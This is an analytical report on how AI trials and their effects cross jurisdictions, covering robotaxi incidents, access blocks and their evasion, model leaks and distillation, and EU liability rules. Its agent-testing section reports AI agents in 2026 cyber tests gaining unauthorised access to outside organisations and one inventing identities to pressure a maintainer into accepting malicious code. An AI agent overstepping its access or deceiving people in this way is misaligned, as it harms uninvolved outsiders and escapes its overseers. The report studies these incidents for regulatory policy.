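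California's order had no force in other states. Texas did not require a permit for driverless cars at the time, and its law barred cities from requiring one. Texas has since passed a law requiring state authorisation, which the state can suspend. Cruise voluntarily halted driverless operations nationwide two days after the order, saying it needed to rebuild public trust. Its chief executive resigned in November, and it dismissed about a quarter of its employees in December.

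General Motors stopped funding Cruise, its robotaxi business, in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. Honda then gave up its plan for a Tokyo service using Cruise's technology. The crash was not the only reason General Motors withdrew. Cruise had lost about $1.9 billion in the nine months before the crash, and General Motors blamed the cost of expansion and growing competition. But Cruise was losing money so fast that it could hardly afford months without passengers. State and federal authorities fined Cruise only about $2.1 million in total.

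Trust in the technology as a whole held up better. In early 2024 the American motoring organisation AAA found that 66 per cent of drivers were afraid of self-driving cars, down from 68 per cent a year earlier. Waymo kept its permits and, five months after the Cruise crash, received approval to charge for driverless rides in Los Angeles. Regulators had lost confidence mainly in Cruise, largely because of what it had failed to tell them. If Cruise had described the dragging at the first meeting, it might still have lost its permits for a time, but it would probably have suffered less damage.

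### Faults that affect a whole fleet

Shared software can also spread improvements. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven past school buses stopped to let children on or off. Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles, so a problem documented largely by one school district led to changes in every city Waymo served. However, Austin recorded further violations after an early update, which suggests that a company can distribute a correction everywhere before knowing that it works.

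A local emergency can overwhelm the remote staff. On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, most of them successfully, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. Cars stood still at junctions and held up other traffic, and Waymo suspended its service that evening. Tests of single cars would have given little warning of the backlog.

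A larger failure occurred in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, when at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in traffic, some on fast elevated roads, with passengers stuck inside. Police provisionally attributed the stoppage to a system failure and reported no injuries. In April the central authorities reportedly stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars across China, which also held back companies whose cars had not failed.

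Since July 2026, California's emergency services have been able to order a robotaxi company to keep its cars out of an area, for example around a fire. The company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. This gives officials some control over the geofence after the permit has been issued. It works only while the cars can receive instructions and drive, so it would not have cleared the roads in Wuhan.

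## How use of a model and copies of it cross borders

A geofence can contain a robotaxi because the car is in one place at a time and its owner controls where it goes. Many AI models instead run on a company's servers, and people can use them from almost anywhere. To keep a trial of such a service within Utah, the company has to identify and locate its users and turn some of them away. If someone else obtains a copy of the model, the company can't limit its use this way, because the copy runs without the company's servers.

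### What location and account checks can establish

A location check usually looks up the user's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Databases match these addresses to countries fairly reliably, but less reliably to cities. The check shows where the connection comes from, which is usually near the user. It cannot distinguish a Utah resident from a tourist in a Salt Lake City hotel, and it would wrongly exclude a resident visiting Ohio.

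To check an account, a company asks for something that ties the user to a country or a name. A phone number or bank card shows which country issued it, but not where the holder lives now. An identity document can establish a person's name, and sometimes their nationality or address, when they open the account, but someone else may be using the account a month later. Doctronic's check is stronger than most because the company can compare a patient's pill bottle with a national prescription network, while the maker of a general chatbot has nothing similar to consult.

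Neither kind of check covers what happens to an answer after the user receives it. A programmer in Paris can ask a chatbot for code and add it to a project she shares with a colleague in Milan. A patient in Provo can forward the adviser's explanation of a drug to his sister in Boise.

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, a limit that these checks could not enforce. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company then disabled both models for all customers. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the technique had exposed only minor software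 flaws, which other public models could also find.

Anthropic did not explain why it had to cut off American customers, at whom the order was not aimed. But an IP address does not show a user's citizenship, and no company could check the passports of hundreds of millions of users in an evening. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers to consider whether they now need ways to establish a user's nationality. Bove (2026) reported that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after two weeks of work with the company.

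### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

The best-studied national block on an AI service was the one on ChatGPT in Italy in 2023. On 31 March, Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train it. The service was unavailable in Italy until 28 April. Programmers in neighbouring countries kept their access, so economists could use GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to compare them with programmers in Italy.

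The first results suggested a sharp but brief effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) followed more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France. Among those who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a new version of a program fell by about 50 per cent in the first two business days, then recovered. Broader measures of their output showed no significant change.

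The economists have since replaced that paper, so the 50 per cent figure is no longer their result. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) compared the output of more than 36,000 programmers on four working days before the ban and four after it. They found no significant overall effect on quantity or quality. Programmers did close fewer "issues" (reported bugs and other tasks). The chance of closing one on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, against an average of 1.4 per cent.

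Less experienced programmers were about 10 per cent more likely to record some output in the first two business days without ChatGPT, and the effect then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that the ChatGPT of early 2023 often produced faulty code, which beginners were slow to notice and correct.

A longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), found a different result. It compared 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before Italy's four-week ban until four weeks after it. Italians' productivity fell by 6.4 per cent when they lost access, and their use of new programming languages fell by 8.4 per cent. When access returned, they took part in 9.6 per cent more code reviews and discussions.

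Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too few to judge software work, which moves through cycles of design, coding and testing. That is a good reason to prefer their estimate, but a longer window also leaves more time for other events to affect it. Because only one country had a ban, anything else that slowed Italian programmers that April would look like an effect of losing ChatGPT. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also uses OpenAI's technology, remained available, so both studies measure the loss of one product rather than of AI in general.

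Some Italians got around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, rose suddenly, as did the use of Tor, a network that conceals IP addresses. They had no daily data on VPN use, and people who searched for a VPN did not necessarily regain access. Bonabi and colleagues conclude from their own checks that evasion was too limited to change their results much. If they are right about the lasting fall in productivity, most of the programmers who relied on ChatGPT probably went without it for a while. A block like Italy's can therefore keep many casual users out of a trial, though some people outside the boundary may still get in.

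### Use in countries without legal access

Scientists in China had a stronger motive than most to get around the limits on access to ChatGPT. OpenAI did not offer it in China, and the Chinese authorities also blocked it. To open an account, a user needed an IP address and a phone number from a permitted country.

Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, looked for signs of ChatGPT in the abstracts of scientific papers posted online before journal publication. They had ChatGPT polish abstracts written before its release, then trained a program to tell the two versions apart. The polished versions contained words such as "delve" and "intricate" unusually often. For the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, they found no significant difference in signs of its use between countries with and without legal access. By August 2023, they estimated that about 22 per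 cent of papers from China, where ChatGPT was not legally available, showed signs of its use, compared with 11 per cent from countries where it was.

Demand in China may have been higher because scientists writing in a second language gain more from a tool that polishes English. To account for this, Bao and colleagues compared Asian countries where English is not an official language. Among these countries, use was still about 2 percentage points higher where ChatGPT was unavailable. They conclude that the restrictions were ineffective in science.

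That conclusion is too strong, because nobody observed China without the restrictions. Chinese scientists might have used ChatGPT even more if they could have opened an account in a minute, and South Korea or Japan may be a poor guide to what they would have done. The program also flagged 2 to 4 per cent of papers written before ChatGPT existed, and it detects a style of writing, not use itself. But those errors alone are unlikely to explain a difference as large as 22 against 11 per cent. Two sign-up checks and a national firewall did not keep ChatGPT out of Chinese science, though people with less at stake than a scientific career may have given up sooner.

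Restrictions are still common. Voidly's *AI Services Censorship Report* (2026) counted 23 countries whose networks restricted at least one of five AI services in April 2026, although some of these findings rest on only a few measurements. The count excludes restrictions by AI companies. For example, China's networks blocked ChatGPT but not Claude, which Anthropic does not offer there.

Unofficial resellers now serve many of the people these limits exclude. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) began with 92 research projects from two 2024 conferences. All 92 used software that connected to a language model over the internet, and 21 connected through an unofficial service. The search eventually found 17 such services in 187 papers, mostly by authors in places such as China where access to some models is restricted.

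Customers of these services often did not get what they had paid for. Zhang and colleagues tested whether 24 models sold by three of the services gave answers that matched those of the models named, and 11 failed. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84 per cent correctly through the official service and about 37 per cent through the unofficial ones. The other 14 services might be better or worse.

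Resale complicates any attempt to trace harm back to a trial. Suppose a reseller offered Utah's prescription adviser to patients in Nevada, and one of them received dangerous advice. If the advice came from a cheaper model sold under the adviser's name, Utah's officials would learn nothing about the product they were testing. The patient would have nobody identifiable to sue. Individuals who disclose little about themselves run 15 of the 17 services, and four services have already closed.

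### How copies get out

The simplest way for a model to spread beyond its developer is for the developer to release it as an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. If the developer later deletes the download page, the existing copies remain. A licence can forbid certain uses, but it can be enforced only against people whom a court can find. Users can also remove the model's safeguards, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes.

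Weights can also leak from a restricted release. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers for non-commercial work. About a week later, someone posted the weights on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating. Meta had chosen the participants and limited what they could do, much as a sandbox does, but keeping the weights private still depended on every participant.

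Someone who steals a model has the same advantage as someone who downloads a leaked one, but the developer may never learn of the theft. A court can order a known thief to delete the files, but nobody can then prove that no other copy exists. Good security makes theft less likely but does not help recover stolen weights.

Distillation trains a new model on a stronger model's answers and does not require the stronger model's weights. The new model mainly acquires the abilities that the developer's questions covered. In March 2023, a team at Stanford University with legitimate access to LLaMA trained the smallest version on 52,000 examples produced by an OpenAI model, for less than $600. The team soon took its public demonstration offline, but it had already published the examples and the training code.

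A trial could produce as many examples as Stanford's whole set if 1,000 participants each asked a new model 52 questions. Participants could use the answers to build only a crude imitation of the model, but a cap on the number of participants would not prevent this on its own. The developer would also have to limit how much each participant can ask and what they may do with the answers.

By 2026 governments were in dispute over distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic acknowledges that distillation is also a standard way for AI companies to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. It objects that rivals broke its terms and regional limits, and that their models are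 unlikely to keep its safeguards.

That September, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They described distillation as the core of these companies' AI development and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its AI industry, according to Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

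Chinese companies probably trained on answers from American models, but whether distillation is the core of their work is much harder to judge. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector. The agencies also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, months before either American model came out. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, but they do not say so.

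One of their accusations is that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. Fable 5 was still one of Anthropic's newest models in mid-June, and Moonshot released K3's weights on 16 July. If the accusation is true, an ability passed from a hosted model to an open one in a few months at most, and anyone can now download the result.

Anthropic can close the accounts it detects, which limits further copying, but it cannot remove what another company's model has already learned. The agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive to make the data less useful. This could harm customers whom a company wrongly suspects. A hospital that sends thousands of questions a day might look like a distiller, and its doctors would not know that the answers had become less reliable.

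Other developers may also reach the same ability independently. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem in many steps before it answers, but did not publish how it trained the model. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which had similar abilities in mathematics and coding, and published its weights and an account of its method. Because DeepSeek has been accused of distillation, it is unclear how much it worked out for itself. But any company could then build on the published method without access to either model. In such a case a regulator has nothing to recall, and often nobody has broken a rule.

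### How far open models are behind

Diffusion lag is the time between the first appearance of an AI capability and its availability from other, less restricted sources. Researchers usually estimate it by taking a new open-weight model's test score and finding when a closed model, one that people can use only through its developer's service, first scored as high.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the state of the art by an average of four months since January. It based this estimate on an index that combines many tests. Its October 2025 estimate was three months.

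The lag is longer for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about seven months for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Semafor reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in cyber capabilities in August.

The estimated lag of open models also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, so its scores on these tests may overstate its ability. If makers of open models do this more than their rivals, the estimate of four to six months is too low.

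Even an accurate measure of how far open models lag behind closed ones describes only the past. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one broad index in June 2026, 3.4 months after a closed model first reached that level. Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, and that lag does not show how long open models would take to get from 51 to 60. For a demanding ability such as finding software flaws, a lag of six months is a reasonable assumption, and a careful regulator would also plan for three or ten months.

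The cost of using a given ability has fallen at the same time. According to Stanford's *AI Index Report* for 2025, the price per million tokens (short pieces of text) fell from $20 in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024 for a model that matched GPT-3.5, the system behind the original ChatGPT, on a broad knowledge test. The best models remain expensive to run, but by the end of a trial a small company may be able to afford to offer an ability that only a large one could afford at the start.

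### When copies arrive before the rule

Suppose a new ability first appears on the day a 12-month trial begins, and the government takes another 12 months to turn the trial's findings into a rule. If the diffusion lag is 6 months, other sources offer the ability from month 6, which is 18 months before the rule takes effect in month 24.

In general, if the trial takes *T* months, rule-making takes *R* months and the diffusion lag is *L* months, the rule arrives *T* + *R* − *L* months after the copies. Varying only the lag gives these results:

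| Diffusion lag | Copies available from | Rule takes effect | Position of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Month 3 | Month 24 | 21 months behind |
| 6 months | Month 6 | Month 24 | 18 months behind |
| 10 months | Month 10 | Month 24 | 14 months behind |
| 24 months | Month 24 | Month 24 | Same time |
| 30 months | Month 30 | Month 24 | 6 months ahead |

Current estimates of the lag all fall between three and ten months, so how late the rule arrives depends less on the uncertainty in the lag than on the government's timetable. With the same six-month lag and the same time for rule-making, a six-month test like those in the FCA's sandbox would leave the rule 12 months behind the copies, and a full 36-month trial in Texas would leave it 42 months behind. Even if the government wrote the rule in a day, a 12-month trial would usually end after the copies had appeared.

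The example assumes that the ability is new on the first day of the trial, which favors the regulator. Doctronic's assistant was already in public use when its trial began. Much of what it does in the trial, such as asking about side effects and comparing the answers with guidelines, may not need one of the best models. If an open-weight model could do this work before the trial started, the lag is zero and the rule is the full 24 months behind.

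A late rule can still bind the clinics, pharmacies and companies that openly use a copy, as well as the original developer. Governments can also act before a trial ends, as Utah did when it changed its thresholds for doctors' checks. The delay matters most where one person with a copy can do serious harm before any authority finds them. In cybersecurity, a six-month lag gives defenders time to use the better model to find and repair flaws before attackers can download a similar one. If the government spends those six months waiting for trial results, defenders lose that advantage.

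### What slows the copies down

An open-weight model that scores well on tests still needs suitable hardware before people can use it as a service. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, according to Tunguz (2026). At one byte per parameter, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. But to answer questions at a useful speed, the weights normally have to be in the memory of specialised chips. At 80 gigabytes per chip, the weights alone need at least 35 chips, and users' conversations need further memory, so copying the model is far cheaper than running it.

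This gives governments something they can still control. The United States already restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips. On 15 November 2026 its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access to such chips, which BIS (2026) says is meant to stop companies getting around those restrictions through data centres in third countries. Limiting computing power can slow the training of new models and make it harder to serve millions of people. It has less effect on smaller models, which may run on a single chip or a good laptop. People can also use a large model without having the hardware themselves, since one company can host a copy and serve customers elsewhere over the internet.

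Another obstacle is skill, since someone has to install the model, adapt it to the task, find its errors and keep it running. A hospital can hire people to do this, but a patient at home probably cannot. Many products also depend on things that are not part of the model. Doctronic needs access to the national prescription records, doctors who can take over difficult cases, and pharmacies that accept its renewals. A company in Texas with an exact copy of the adviser would have none of these, and Utah's waiver would not protect it. But it could start advising patients about their medicines on the first day, and patients could stop taking a drug on that advice without involving a pharmacy.

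## When an AI agent under test affects outsiders

An AI agent is a model that takes actions through software, for example by running programs, sending messages or logging in to websites. It can affect any computer it can connect to and the people who depend on that computer. By contrast, a chatbot's answer has no effect until somebody uses it, and a robotaxi can hit only the people and objects on the street where it is driving. Doctronic's adviser connects to a records network and pharmacies that its makers chose in advance. An agent with open internet access chooses its connections as it works, so nobody can list in advance all the outsiders it might affect.

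### The tests of 2026

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. Nine days later, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during similar tests. In August, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, published its *Incident Report*, which lists 19 unauthorised actions by agents on the live internet.

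Hugging Face had noticed and announced the intrusion before OpenAI identified its own models as the cause. OpenAI's models also used four accounts on four other services. Anthropic did not name the three affected organisations. One had several hundred rows of live data in a database that the model entered. Another was a security company that the model had not targeted and had no information about. In AISI's most serious case, an agent invented identities to pressure the maintainer of a volunteer project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

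Laboratories and institutes ran these tests outside any regulatory sandbox, so no regulator had admitted the companies to a scheme, agreed a plan with them or waived a rule. The testers had also told the agents to attack computers and had switched off some safeguards. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Stokel-Walker in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. A travel-booking agent in a sandbox would have a milder task and normally keep its safeguards.

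Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found ten among 122. These frequencies are no basis for predicting what would happen in a sandbox.

The tests provide better evidence about whether anybody would notice. Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April, but the company found them only in late July, when it searched its records after OpenAI's announcement. The two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. AISI has specialist staff and supervised its own test, yet the unauthorised actions began on 25 July and its security team did not raise the alarm until 28 July. A regulator that waits for complaints and company reports, as Utah largely does, could easily miss an agent's effects on outsiders.

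### Who pays an outsider

Suppose the Madrid start-up in Spain's sandbox adds an agent that checks job applicants' qualifications online. The agent guesses a password and opens a university's student records. Neither the university nor its students agreed to take part.

Article 57 of the AI Act leaves the start-up liable under existing EU and national law for damage to third parties, and Article 60 does the same for real-world tests outside a sandbox. The university can therefore still sue, but neither article makes its claim easier to win. They also don't require the start-up to carry insurance, as Próspera requires of its medical companies, or to hold money in reserve, as the FCA required of some firms, so the university may get nothing if the start-up goes bankrupt.

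Because the sandbox protects participants from fines, outsiders' right to sue matters more. The authority can still suspend the test, but suspending it does not compensate the university for its investigation or repairs.

In an ordinary negligence claim, the university would have to prove that the start-up was careless and that the carelessness caused the damage. Most of the evidence is in the start-up's logs. The Commission proposed a directive in 2022 that would have helped claimants obtain such evidence, but withdrew it in 2025.

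Under product liability law, a claimant must prove that a defect caused the damage, but need not prove carelessness. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, which rules out the university and would rule out Hugging Face. A student could claim for destroyed personal files or a medically recognised psychological injury, but not simply because the agent had read a record. Data-protection law might give the student a separate claim.

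Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, says a manufacturer can also argue in its defence that the product left its control against the manufacturer's will (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). He asks whether that should be enough, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent it. Examining the precautions seems clearly better, because otherwise a company that took none could use the same defence as one that took many.

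Laws against hacking fit these cases badly because they usually punish someone who knowingly enters a system without permission. The start-up could argue that nobody there knew what the agent was doing. An American court may soon consider a similar question. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a legal non-profit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

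An outsider may also struggle to work out whom to sue. Irregular, an outside company, provided the environment for the tests in which Claude reached the three organisations. Anthropic attributes the failure partly to a misunderstanding between the two companies, but says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This commits Anthropic to repairing its procedures, but not to compensating the victims. In the other test, AISI, a government body, was running models from two American companies and had disabled their filters as a trusted partner. If the maintainer had accepted the malicious code and suffered a loss, each organisation involved could have blamed another.

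A sandbox raises the same difficulty when the authority has helped to design the test. Article 57 has no rule on the authority's liability for harm caused by its own advice, so that liability depends on national law. Utah's agreement settles the question in the state's favour, at Doctronic's expense. Outsiders would be better served if the firm running the test had to pay first and then recover the money from its partners, because the firm knows who those partners are and what each did.

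### Consent covers only the people enrolled

The Act's consent rules would not protect the university or its students. Article 61 requires informed consent from the "subjects" of a real-world test, whom the Act defines as natural persons who take part in it. The job applicants are subjects if they enrol, but the university is not a natural person and its students are not taking part.

The firm at least knew of the 40 applicants who refused to let the software rank them. An agent can affect people the firm has never heard of, and they may not know that a test is under way. People who do not know they are involved cannot use a right to withdraw. The project maintainer in AISI's test, for example, was dealing with false identities and so could not have objected to being part of an experiment.

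Requiring consent from everyone an agent might affect would rule out any test with open internet access. Excusing a firm from getting consent from outsiders it could not foresee affecting would be practical, but it would reward the firm for not looking ahead. The fairer approach is to limit which systems the agent can reach and ask the owners of those systems for permission. In the Madrid example, the start-up could get permission from ten universities and block the agent's access to all others.

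### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system or model goes on the market or into service, except for real-world testing. Other EU law still applies to the exempt activities, so the exemption does not cancel a victim's claim for damages.

The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the requirements. A laboratory test that accidentally reaches a stranger's computer does not fit this definition well, because the tester did not mean to gather data there and breaking into that computer was not the system's intended purpose. But the exemption seems to have been written for tests confined to the laboratory, and this test no longer is.

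Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, reads the Act narrowly. Bot Mutiny reports that he told Euronews the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and that an agent which escapes during development has hardly been "put into service". The Act's wording supports his second point, since it uses that phrase for supplying a system for its first use or using it oneself, in both cases for its intended purpose.

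A Commission official gave Euronews a broader reading. The Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as the official says happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison explains why somebody should be responsible, but not why this particular law applies. The official's rule also makes coverage a matter of luck, since a careless test in which an agent broke into a company would fall under the Act only if that company had European customers. It is also unclear how the rule would apply to a test like AISI's, in which the agents were allowed onto the internet and did not escape.

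The Commission's better argument is that companies providing the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control. It told Soares that these duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its training. On this reading, a company breaches its duties by failing to prepare properly for the test, wherever the agent ends up.

This argument is stronger for models that are already on sale. Anthropic had customers using Mythos 5 in June, although it does not say when that model's incident took place. The argument is weaker for OpenAI's internal prototype, which the company never intended to release, because OpenAI could say it was still in the phase that Article 2 exempts.

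### From information requests to a planned investigation

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their availability and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents in July, so they might argue that the Commission cannot fine them for conduct before its powers began.

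Both companies first handed over documents voluntarily. The Commission's AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, spoke about the requests in Dublin on 14 October without naming the companies. Five days earlier she had met the Act's panel of scientific advisers and also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

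In November the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month, though the decision might slip to January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This reasoning is close to the Commission's argument about a model's whole lifecycle, and regulators using it would not have to prove that an escaped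 agent had been put on the market.

A formal investigation could settle how far the Act applies to testing, probably after a court case. It would not compensate the victims, because fines do not go to them.

### Who has to be told

Outsiders can sue or repair the damage only after they learn what happened, but reporting duties are strongest towards regulators and weakest towards the people affected.

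| Who is told | Duty under EU law | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| National regulator | A firm must report a serious incident in a real-world test, normally within 15 days | Some break-ins may not count as serious incidents |
| EU AI Office | Developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents without undue delay | The companies may dispute that this covers models under test |
| Data-protection authority | An organisation must report a breach of its personal data within 72 hours of learning of it, unless a risk to people is unlikely | The organisation may not know about the breach |
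| The organisation affected | The AI Act contains no general duty to tell it | It depends largely on the tester |
| Governments outside the EU | The AI Act contains no general duty to tell them | They may learn of the incident from the press |

The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, to a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or to a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. If the Madrid agent opened private student files, the start-up would probably have to report the incident as a breach of data-protection rights. If the agent entered a system that held only course timetables and damaged nothing, the start-up might not have to report the incident, even though the same agent could open private files the next day.

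Companies also do not always report incidents when they should. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report on an incident in May, when its models left a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. The Act's scientific advisers fear that many other incidents go unreported.

Anthropic identified the incidents on 24 July and sent notices to the affected organisations on 27 July, although it had still not reached one of the three when it published its account. For any organisation that a model had entered in April, the notice came about three months after the break-in. If such an organisation held Europeans' personal data, its 72 hours for reporting the breach would have started only when it learned of the breach, so its customers would also have had to wait to find out. AISI's agents had contacted users on GitHub, and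 AISI worked with GitHub to notify them.

A victim that knows about the intrusion can complain to the AI Office. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes an online tool that people and companies can use to report suspected breaches of the Act. A report may lead to enforcement, but the tool does not help an organisation that has not discovered the intrusion. Requiring the tester to tell every identifiable victim would solve most of this problem with little extra work, since the tester has the logs.

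Other governments depend even more on voluntary disclosure. Punto Informatico reports that agents attacked European, Australian and American websites in the incidents of 2026. In November, months after the first disclosures, the Commission was still asking where the EU had been affected. Virkkunen expects such incidents to recur, often across borders, and is seeking international rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Until governments agree on such rules, a regulator in Madrid that learns of a break-in at an Australian hospital, for example, has no general duty under the AI Act to tell the Australian authorities.

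## How permissions and rules spread between jurisdictions

Article 58 of the EU AI Act, in the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission's detailed rules to ensure that participation in one EU country's sandbox is "mutually and uniformly recognised and carries the same legal effects across the Union".

### From a Spanish sandbox to a French employer

Suppose the Madrid start-up leaves Spain's sandbox early in 2028 and sells its ranking software to an employer in Lyon. If French inspectors examine the software, they must take the Spanish documents positively into account, as Spanish inspectors would.

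French authorities probably cannot fine a start-up under the AI Act for anything it did in a Spanish sandbox while following the sandbox plan and the Spanish authority's guidance. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 57* bars fines by "the authorities" without limiting the ban to those of one country. The protection covers only what the start-up did in the sandbox, so France can fine it if it later changes the software in a way that breaks the Act.

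To sell in France, the start-up must assess its software and declare that it meets the Act's requirements, because recognition does not give it permission to sell there. The declaration is valid throughout the EU. A competitor that never entered a sandbox can make the same declaration.

The European Commission's 2025 draft of the detailed rules mentioned mutual recognition in its recitals, but none of its ten articles explained what an authority should do when it disagrees with another's conclusions. Suppose the Spanish authority accepted a fairness test that compared men with women, but the French authority thinks the start-up should also have tested for disability. The French authority has to consider the Spanish report, but the Act doesn't make Spanish guidance binding on it. The draft would at least let the French authority ask the Spanish one for more information about the system.

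### Where a second authority can object

France has no general veto over which companies Spain admits to its sandbox. When authorities plan a real-world test inside a sandbox, Article 58 requires them to cooperate with authorities in other countries "where appropriate" to keep their practices consistent. France has more say if a start-up from Spain's sandbox runs a test outside the sandbox on applicants in Lyon, because the start-up must then send its test plan to the French authority.

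France's main powers begin once the software is on sale. The European Commission's *Article 79* summarises the procedure. If the French authority finds that the software presents a risk and breaks the Act, it can order the start-up to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the start-up does not do enough, France can provisionally restrict or ban the software, and must tell the Commission and the other member states.

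Spain can then defend the product it supervised by objecting to the French measure. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 81 Union Safeguard Procedure*, other countries normally have three months to object to a national measure, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice that the AI Act prohibits. If a country objects, the Commission must consult the French authority and the company and evaluate the measure. If the Commission considers the measure unjustified, France must withdraw it. If nobody objects in time, the Act treats the measure as justified, and authorities across the EU must also restrict the product.

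France can also act without showing that the start-up broke the Act or that Spain gave bad advice. The AI Act's *Article 82 Compliant AI systems which present a risk* (2024) covers high-risk systems that meet every requirement but still threaten health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests. The French authority can require the start-up to remove the risk.

These powers give France a reasonable chance of stopping a bad product, but only after people in France have started using it. They work best when the fault is visible. An applicant in Lyon who never hears back from an employer is unlikely to suspect the software, so the French authority may have no complaint to investigate.

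A joint sandbox would give France an earlier say, because French and Spanish officials could agree on the fairness test before the trial began. However, the start-up would have to satisfy both. The Commission's draft encouraged countries to set up joint sandboxes through framework agreements, such as a memorandum of understanding.

### Whether firms will choose the least strict sandbox

Regulatory arbitrage means choosing a jurisdiction because its rules or supervision are lighter. The AI Act is the same in every member state, so a firm looking for an easy sandbox would compare how authorities interpret the Act and how closely they supervise. Marcelin warns that this could lead to inconsistent enforcement.

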